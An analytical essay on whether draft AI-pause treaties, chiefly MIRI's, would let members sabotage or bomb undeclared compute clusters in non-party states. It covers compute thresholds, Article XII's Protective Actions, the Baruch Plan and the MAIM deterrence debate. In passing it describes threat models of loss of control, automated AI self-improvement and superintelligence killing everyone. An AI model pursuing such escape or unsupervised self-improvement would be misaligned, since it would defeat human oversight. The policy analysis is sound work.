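# Coercive measures against unregistered AI compute clusters in states outside a treaty

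## What is an unregistered cluster, and why would a treaty need to reach non-parties?

An AI cluster is a group of specialised computer chips wired together to work on one calculation. Companies use the largest clusters to train AI systems. Several proposals for limiting advanced AI would have every state declare its large clusters to an international body and let inspectors monitor what the chips do, roughly as states declare nuclear plants today. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If a country outside it builds a large cluster, in secret or openly, the members must either tolerate the cluster or apply pressure, which could range from withholding chips to launching air strikes. No such treaty is in force, so writing on the subject still consists of draft treaties, analogies with nuclear weapons, and arguments about what states should do.

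*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides one full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards ASI, possibly for decades.

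### Chips, clusters and the register

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (up to trillions) that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the system's output improves. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

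The drafts measure chips against the Nvidia H100, which performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chip supplies it. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 per cent of the maximum, a single H100 would need about 240 years to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers therefore split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so frontier training has needed large clusters with fast internal links.

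The MIRI draft sets a much lower threshold. It defines a covered chip cluster as any linked set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be covered, but two would not, because they total exactly 16. Hardly any individuals own 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

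A member state would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and interconnections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would continuously monitor what the chips were doing, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

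An unregistered cluster is one that is large enough to fall under the treaty's rules but that nobody has declared to the monitoring body. This is a violation in a member state, but it may not be in a state that never joined the treaty or has withdrawn from it. In that case, "unregistered" means only that the coalition's inspectors have no access to the cluster.

The drafts regulate hardware because software is much harder to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A coalition that included these firms' home countries would control most of what a non-party needs to build a cluster.

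### Sixteen chips or ten thousand

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². How long a cluster needs to reach a given total is a matter of division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (H100-equivalents × 990 × 10¹² × utilisation)

Sixteen H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about 160 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes and adds 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

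| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that a prohibited run on the 16 chips would take two years, not five, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, and their definition of FLOP counts each of these lower-precision operations as a full operation. They call a prohibited run on an undeclared cluster of that size "somewhat impractical", which seems right, though a patient government could wait two years.

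Ten thousand chips would cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price, not counting the building and the power supply, and many governments could afford that. Once the chips are running, the state can cross the treaty's limit in less time than it takes to convene a summit, so nearly all of the coalition's warning would have to come earlier, while the state was buying chips, putting up the building and connecting the electricity.

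The breakout time, from a state's decision to build a prohibited system to its success, would be longer than three days. The three-day figure leaves out everything that happens before the chips are installed. It also covers only the time needed to reach the draft's limit, which is deliberately set below the size of models that already existed in 2025 without disaster. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, as Scher and colleagues concede. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need about ten months for the final run alone, and the developers would presumably need many experiments first.

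The starting point matters at least as much. If the world had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Their draft allows chips to remain because people use them for beneficial purposes, and accepts a shorter warning as a result.

### Why the limit would have to bind everyone

The case for reaching non-parties is that a pause by some developers leaves the next one free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on others, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both figures measure the time to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it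 is unclear how far that point is from ASI.

States have usually accepted that some countries will remain outside arms control treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and built nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from it and did the same. The NPT still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence could not survive such exceptions, because they believe a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would threaten every country, including the builder's own.

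Better algorithms make the outsider problem worse over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to an estimate the MIRI draft relies on. If that continued for four years, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about an eightieth as much, and the 16-chip set that needed five years would need a little over three weeks. The draft would ban much of the research that drives this trend, but a ban among members does not stop researchers in a non-party. Once they publish a better method, anyone with chips can use it.

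Scher and colleagues expect few states to remain outside the treaty, since a coalition that included both the United States and China could attract or pressure nearly everyone else. That is plausible, but they are describing a world in which both governments are already alarmed.

The main reason to doubt the case for universal reach is that experts disagree about whether and when AI will become this dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the danger seriously but reviews a wide range of views. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect such systems within a decade and a few maintain that they already exist, while critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad reject the idea that AI will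 improve itself explosively. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a thing that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply, fairly, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI does come to outperform humans at everything.

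Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their argument doesn't need certainty. This is a strong reason for members to restrain themselves, since restraint mostly just delays benefits, but a weaker reason to coerce another country. Sabotaging or bombing that country's facilities carries its own chance of catastrophe, and people who put the AI risk at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent will not agree on when that gamble is worth taking. The coalition can leave a small outsider alone for a while and keep talking to it if dangerous systems are twenty years away, but probably not if they are two years away. And if the world could recover from the danger, a treaty with gaps would be worth having, just as the NPT is.

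### Who the outsider is

Four actors might run an unregistered cluster: a state that never joined the treaty, a state that withdrew, a company operating in a non-party, or a member that cheats. Coercion against non-parties mainly means coercion against the first two.

A state that never joined has accepted no limits and given the coalition no information. It would also have had trouble buying chips, since members would normally refuse to sell them. A state that withdrew, by contrast, bought chips legitimately, perhaps built factories to make more, and left behind a register of its clusters' locations. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must cooperate in giving up the capacity to pursue ASI. A government leaving in order to build ASI seems to have little reason to cooperate, so the draft also makes chip-making equipment harder to transfer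 between members than the chips themselves.

When a company runs an unregistered cluster in a state outside the treaty, the host government may be backing the company, ignoring it, or unable to control it, and the coalition would want to know which before acting. A member state that cheats, by contrast, has already agreed to inspections and a procedure for settling disputes, so the coalition can try those before using force.

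Taiwan fits none of these neatly. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard for it to join a treaty formally. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than this. In September 2026 President Trump gathered several AI executives to sign a voluntary accord that places no obligation on any state. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

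That same month, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the US version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

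Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent described only one new point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

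Wider talks are at an even earlier stage. At a November summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security". He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, which would put mild pressure on outsiders but is so far only a suggestion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years, but no commitment to binding limits.

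MIRI sketches a path to its treaty in which secure channels between officials come in the second stage, followed by negotiations over verifiable training limits. The September channel is part of the second stage. Trump's position is the larger obstacle, because the draft treaty makes the United States one of two founding members with a veto.

### The ladder of measures

If a treaty did come into force, its members could choose among five broad kinds of measure against a non-party, here roughly in order of violence:

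- Denial of chips: members refuse to sell the state AI chips or the equipment for making them.
- Sanctions: members restrict its trade, freeze its assets or bar its officials from travelling.
- Interdiction: members stop and seize chips on their way to it.
- Covert sabotage: members secretly damage or disrupt the cluster, for example through a cyber operation.
- Open attack: members disable or destroy the cluster by military force.

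The MIRI draft groups sabotage, seizure and force under the name Protective Actions and treats them as a last resort, but the speed of training on a large cluster favors using them early. Denial and interdiction work only before the chips arrive, and sanctions work by changing a government's mind, which is unlikely to happen within three days. Once a large cluster is running, sabotage and attack are the only listed measures that act on the machines themselves, and the coalition can use them only if it knows where the machines are.

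## What would the draft treaties allow against a non-party?

Both of MIRI's 2025 drafts would let a member state sabotage, seize or bomb a cluster in a country that never joined the treaty. Arms control agreements usually do not mention that possibility. The idea of stating it explicitly has two antecedents, a 1946 American plan for atomic energy and a 2023 magazine article.

### The Baruch Plan and the rogue data centre

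On 14 June 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take control of atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch wrote most of the proposal, starting from a report that two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had drawn up that March. Baruch added that any state that broke the rules would be certain to face penalties, and that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto over those penalties. A veto would have let the Soviet Union or the United States protect itself or an ally.

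The Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan that December. One reason was the order of the steps. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Moscow would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in exchange for a promise that Washington would give up its own bombs later. Negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, draws the broader lesson that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity. Both explanations seem right, and the veto connects them. Without a veto, a majority could vote to punish a state in the minority, where the Soviet Union expected to be in 1946.

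*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the period from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That should encourage MIRI, although in this case the support was lost during negotiation over the terms.

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in the *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that governments should shut down every large AI cluster, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. In the article's one sentence on countries outside the agreement, he wrote that if intelligence showed such a country was building a cluster, governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies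 should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky thus treated building the cluster as enough to justify an attack, whatever the chips were doing. He did not say who would decide to attack, what they would try first or who would review the decision afterwards. The MIRI drafts specify all three and allow an attack under narrower conditions.

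### What outsiders could buy, and who would watch them

The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The draft warns that its authors are not policymakers, are not well versed in international law and guessed many of the numbers. The November report by Scher and colleagues uses much of the same text but changes who is in charge.

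The book's draft has the same two main limits as the November report, 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster. The cluster limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe. Both drafts also set a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of any model that predates the treaty. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A government with modest hardware could improve one of those instead of training a new one from scratch.

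These limits are promises that members make about their own territory. Under Article I, only members have the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. Members also promise to assist, or at least not impede, each other's reasonable measures against ASI development in non-parties. A member could therefore decline to join an air strike that counted as reasonable, but could not impede it.

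Article VI turns the reservation into trade rules. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval. Sales of chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party carry a presumption of denial, so they are refused unless the treaty's technical staff find a reason to approve them. A less conspicuous paragraph goes much further by barring members from selling a non-party any other "advanced" chip without authorisation. The drafts define an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes all modern phone and laptop processors. On its face, the paragraph would put a non-party's supply of ordinary electronics under the coalition's control, though the technical staff could approve those sales routinely.

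A non-party could still rent computing power from a monitored data centre in a member state. Scher and colleagues say members could cut off this access too, along with access to AI models over the internet.

Article X encourages but does not require members to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work in non-parties by satellite, signals interception and cyber means. Scher and colleagues did not make this mandatory because they think any government that understood the danger would spy anyway. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The definition of whistleblower does not depend on nationality, so an engineer who reported a hidden cluster in her own non-party country would seem to qualify.

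An accused non-party would have fewer protections than an accused member. When one member suspects another, the suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and the treaty's executive council can order an inspection with 24 hours' notice. An innocent member could therefore clear its name within about a week. The council may ask a non-party for information, but neither draft gives a non-party a hearing or a right to invite inspectors. This is partly unavoidable, because a state outside the treaty has not agreed to any procedure. But the coalition would be acting on weaker evidence in the cases where it might use force. The drafters could have partly fixed this by letting any state request an inspection of its own site.

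### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII is almost the same in both drafts. It begins by invoking the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts, on a contestable reading of that right, that self-defence against ASI may require pre-emptive action.

A member may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is conducting activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of the treaty's main articles, or imminently intends to. Neither draft defines "credible evidence" or assigns anyone to judge it before the member acts.

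The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Normally the member should first try other measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It doesn't have to show that these have failed, and it may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large running cluster can pass the training limit before any sanction takes effect, so a member facing one could plausibly claim an emergency every time. The duty to try peaceful measures first would therefore mostly protect small clusters.

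Members may then sabotage AI development through cyber operations, intercept or seize clusters, and use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. They may also disable facilities or assets "directly enabling AI development", which could include a chip factory. The list of permitted measures does not include attacks on people. Attackers must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only where practical and "subject to mission requirements".

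A member may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It may not occupy territory permanently, though temporary occupation apparently isn't forbidden. When it begins, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it commits to stop. It must stop when the treaty's staff certify that the targeted activities have ended, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its clusters, or when the member concludes that the threat has abated.

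Other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. Within the coalition, this might keep China from retaliating for an American strike on a third country. But the promise does not bind the country under attack or its allies outside the treaty.

The executive council reviews every action. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

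### Leaving the treaty

A state that gives notice of withdrawal under Article XV has 12 months to remove its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, under the coalition's supervision. Afterwards it is a non-party like any other and remains subject to Article XII. Article XV also includes an acknowledgement that cooperation helps the other members avoid using force, which comes close to a threat.

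Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when the country had already left the NPT. They concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme. Since a departing government might keep its chips, they suggest stronger safeguards. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep running, or members could place the most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would disable a departing country's chips without an attack, and probably faster than sanctions would work. They would not work against a country that had never joined and had built or smuggled its own chips.

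### Who decides

Under both drafts, a single member may act on its own judgement before any vote. The councils have a role only afterwards, and the drafts set them up very differently.

In the book's draft, the council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold one each, and the full membership elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The council decides its review of a Protective Action by simple majority, the default rule, and two-thirds of its members, or ten, must be present. The draft leaves unclear whether the majority for this kind of decision is of the members present or of all 15. If it is of those present, as few as six states could condemn an American or Chinese air strike; otherwise it would take eight.

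Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with the United States and China and may add other members. All "proactive" decisions need consensus. They don't explain what counts as proactive, but they provide no other voting rule, so a finding against a member would presumably need consensus too. The United States or China could then block any criticism of its own strike. A smaller member that carried out an attack would also escape censure if either of them approved of it.

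The book's council is clearly the better check on abuse. As in Baruch's proposal, no state could veto penalties. It also shares that proposal's weakness, because the United States and China would have to accept penalties from a majority they don't control. The November report gives these two states a special position because no treaty works without them. Instead of the council, it offers a non-party a review that can't go against either of them, although they are the two states most able to attack it.

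A third draft avoids the problem by leaving out the use of force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, proposes the same initial ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, though it counts 32-bit operations. Its members would report to the Security Council anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI, and would investigate credible threats. They would also prepare and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run quickly. They would settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means.

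| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force against a non-party | Any member may use it on credible evidence | Any member may use it on credible evidence | No provision |
| Body that reviews or responds | 15-seat council | Council of the United States and China at first | UN Security Council |
| Voting rule | Simple majority, no veto | Consensus | Permanent members have a veto |
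| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, so nearly every country might be a non-party at first. The treaty would give its members no new powers against those countries, though a member could still impose sanctions or export controls under its own laws. A permanent member of the Security Council that stayed outside the treaty could veto any Council action against itself. The treaty is much weaker than MIRI's, but it would require much less of governments.

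### A cluster of 20 chips

Suppose a non-party runs an undeclared cluster of 20 H100-equivalents. The chips would cost about $625,000 at 2025 prices. The cluster exceeds the 16-chip threshold, so it would violate Article V in a member state. Would the treaty allow a member to bomb it?

Article XII requires both a violation and activities *aimed at* ASI, so possessing the chips would not be enough. (A non-party can't violate a treaty it never joined, so "violation" must mean conduct that would be a violation if a member did it.) Both drafts make the aim easier to prove. Under Article II, everyone must assume that AI development aims at ASI if it lacks the treaty body's authorisation and also breaches the training limits in Article IV. If the 20 chips only run existing chatbots or forecast the weather, they breach no training limit, so this assumption doesn't apply. A member would then need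 other evidence that the government was pursuing ASI.

If the chips are training a model, the answer depends on the size of the run. The table shows how long a run would take on 20 H100-equivalents, first at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic and then under Scher and colleagues' more optimistic assumptions.

| Limit in Article IV | 40%, 16-bit | 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: members must report the run | 15 days | 6 days |
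| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of older models | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on all training | 4 years | 19 months |

Training a new model on these 20 chips would take years to reach the ban. A breach is more likely to come from further training of a downloaded model, which could pass 10²³ FLOP within months. The drafts don't settle whether the lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, counts as one of their "limits". In the book's draft, members must report a run of that size in advance, and 30 days of silence from the treaty body counts as approval. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A non-party would have no such inspectors, so a hawkish member could argue that any run of more than two weeks on these chips breached Article IV and therefore aimed at ASI. It seems more natural to read "limits" as the outright bans.

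The limits could also change. Where delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical staff can change the training thresholds and the cluster size limit immediately, for up to 30 days before the council must approve. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 chips. A non-party with 10 chips could then exceed the limit without having bought any more.

Even if a member has credible evidence that a run will pass 10²³ FLOP, the "necessary and proportionate" requirement should rule out an air strike. The member would have months to negotiate, impose sanctions or stop replacement chips from arriving, so the emergency exception doesn't apply and force isn't the last resort. A run of that size on an old model is also very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, so bombing a building in a foreign city over it would be far out of proportion. A cyber operation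 that only interrupted the run would be easier to defend.

A neutral judge would probably apply the words that way, but the attacker applies them first. The preamble commits members to the view that ASI would kill everyone, and a note in both drafts compares the creation of a single ASI to a mass thermonuclear exchange. To a government that takes this literally, even a one-in-a-million chance of ASI is equivalent to thousands of expected deaths, and a small air strike can look proportionate. Neither draft specifies how likely the danger has to be. A probability threshold would be hard to agree on and harder to measure against, but without one the proportionality test does little to constrain a frightened government. The text therefore permits an attack on 20 chips only in unusual circumstances, but leaves the attacker to judge whether they exist.

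The drafters could easily close most of this gap by limiting force to clusters above, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents and allowing only sanctions and sabotage against smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The council would need the power to revise the threshold, because better algorithms would require lowering it over time and a state might spread its chips over many small sites to stay under it.

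### Why write it down?

Scher and colleagues note that they could have left Article XII out, since similar agreements often keep threats of this kind implicit. They cite the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes as evidence that states act against feared weapons programmes whatever the treaties contain. They made the threat explicit because a state that knows what will happen to it is easier to deter, and because a written clause can include limits that help to prevent misuse.

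The second reason is stronger. As Scher and colleagues admit, no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires, so the realistic alternative to Article XII may be force without a public statement, a stopping rule or a review. The deterrence argument requires a clearer treaty text, because a government can't easily avoid forbidden acts if it can't tell whether two weeks of training on 20 chips is forbidden.

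One objection to Yudkowsky's 2023 article also applies to the draft treaties. On the Effective Altruism Forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter defended the article as a call for enforceable treaties, and another replied that it went considerably further because Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. MIRI answers that an ASI built by a non-party would kill people in member states too, and that the non-party can have supervised chips if it joins. This explains why members would want to act, but the non-party still has not consented, and whether the coalition needs its consent is a question of international law.

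Others doubted the estimate of the danger. A LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought that nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged at a risk of about 1 per cent and embrace them at a risk above 50 per cent. Scher and colleagues' case for a treaty requires only a 10 per cent risk, but members declare in the preamble that ASI would kill everyone. A state may well have stayed outside the treaty because it disagrees, and it would then see an attack on its data centre as aggression.

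Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticised Yudkowsky for asking readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war that the measures he proposed might cause. The drafts partly address this criticism. They contain nothing like his line about accepting a nuclear exchange, and they acknowledge that Protective Actions are harmful and can escalate. But Article XII makes no exception for non-parties with nuclear weapons.

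## Can the threat of sabotage deter an AI project without a treaty?

Governments can threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without a treaty. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that such threats could restrain a race to ASI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would refrain from bidding for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Critics have mostly considered the United States and China, so their objections need some adjusting before they apply to a weaker state outside the treaty.

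### The proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promise not to use that power, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They therefore have a strong motive to stop the project, and at present the means to do so. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

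The threatened state would begin by spying and then move up to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It would next turn to overt cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to attacks on things unrelated to AI. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

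Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended ways to keep sabotage from escalating. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and accept some inspection of them. They would also avoid fortifying the centres so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say the minimal version needs no new treaty, though more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

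The 2025 paper treated terrorists and other rogue actors separately, under the heading of nonproliferation. Governments would track AI chips and restrict their export, protect trained models from theft, and require safeguards in AI systems. The separation makes sense because a terrorist group that misuses someone else's model has no large data centre to threaten. A small state with its own cluster has one, so both the threat of sabotage and nonproliferation measures could apply to it.

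MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, states threaten to disrupt an AI project before it succeeds, which deterrence theorists call denial, whereas nuclear states threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

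In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. The difference matters most for timing, because a leader whose nuclear weapons will survive an attack has time to check a warning. Under MAIM, a leader who waits too long may face a rival whose AI can already block the sabotage, so even doubtful intelligence becomes a reason to act.

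### What the target has to lose

In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

A little algebra shows how demanding this makes deterrence. Suppose success is worth V to the government, the project costs C, and sabotage stops it with probability p. If sabotage costs the government nothing beyond the project itself, carrying on pays on average whenever

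(1 − p) × V > C

If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, the government should carry on unless sabotage is more than 99 per cent likely to work. Now suppose the attacker adds a punishment, D, whenever the sabotage works. Carrying on then pays only if

(1 − p) × V > C + p × D

If the punishment is as bad as success is good, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to deter.

Abecassis reaches much the same conclusion. He doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and spread their hardware over many sites. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or air strikes halted AI development. There were only a handful of games and the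 players may have been wrong, but the results don't support the idea that sabotage would work 99 times in 100. The attacker would therefore need to threaten things other than AI, which is much more likely to start a war. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often dislike risk, so a cautious government might give up sooner than the algebra implies.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the rival carried on. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying the project despite repeated warnings, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. Both points may be true, but they describe how to slow a state that the threat has failed to deter.

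Their better reply is to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research, so that the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. The RAND objection assumes that the target must give up its whole programme. If it only has to give up one method, it can comply and keep its data centres and nearly all the income from them, both of which it may lose if it refuses. But this reply only works for narrow demands. The more the threatening state asks for, the smaller the difference between what the target loses by complying and what it loses by being attacked, and the RAND objection applies again.

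### Fully automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja call this method an intelligence recursion and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Hendrycks's usual example is thousands of AIs doing all the research needed to build their successors. If the AIs could do ten years of research in one year, a state a few months ahead of its rivals might soon be years ahead. People would also have little time to supervise the work, which would make loss of control more likely.

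Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. He cites people who think a recursion might happen too fast for outsiders to notice and respond. He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state automates a bit more of its research each month and never takes a step large enough to justify an attack.

Moving the line earlier is hard. A threatening state could object to any model capable of automating AI research, but developers don't build that ability separately. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict exactly how good their next model will be, and they often improve it considerably after training, for instance by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about this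 difficulty.

It is also unclear what else would trigger MAIM. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superintelligent ability in cyber operations or in making biological weapons would be enough, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Nobody has seen a recursion, so both sides are forecasting. Even if it took months, that would be enough time only if the rival noticed it near the beginning.

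They argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still obey them. Where talking fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal to the target that it has gone too far.

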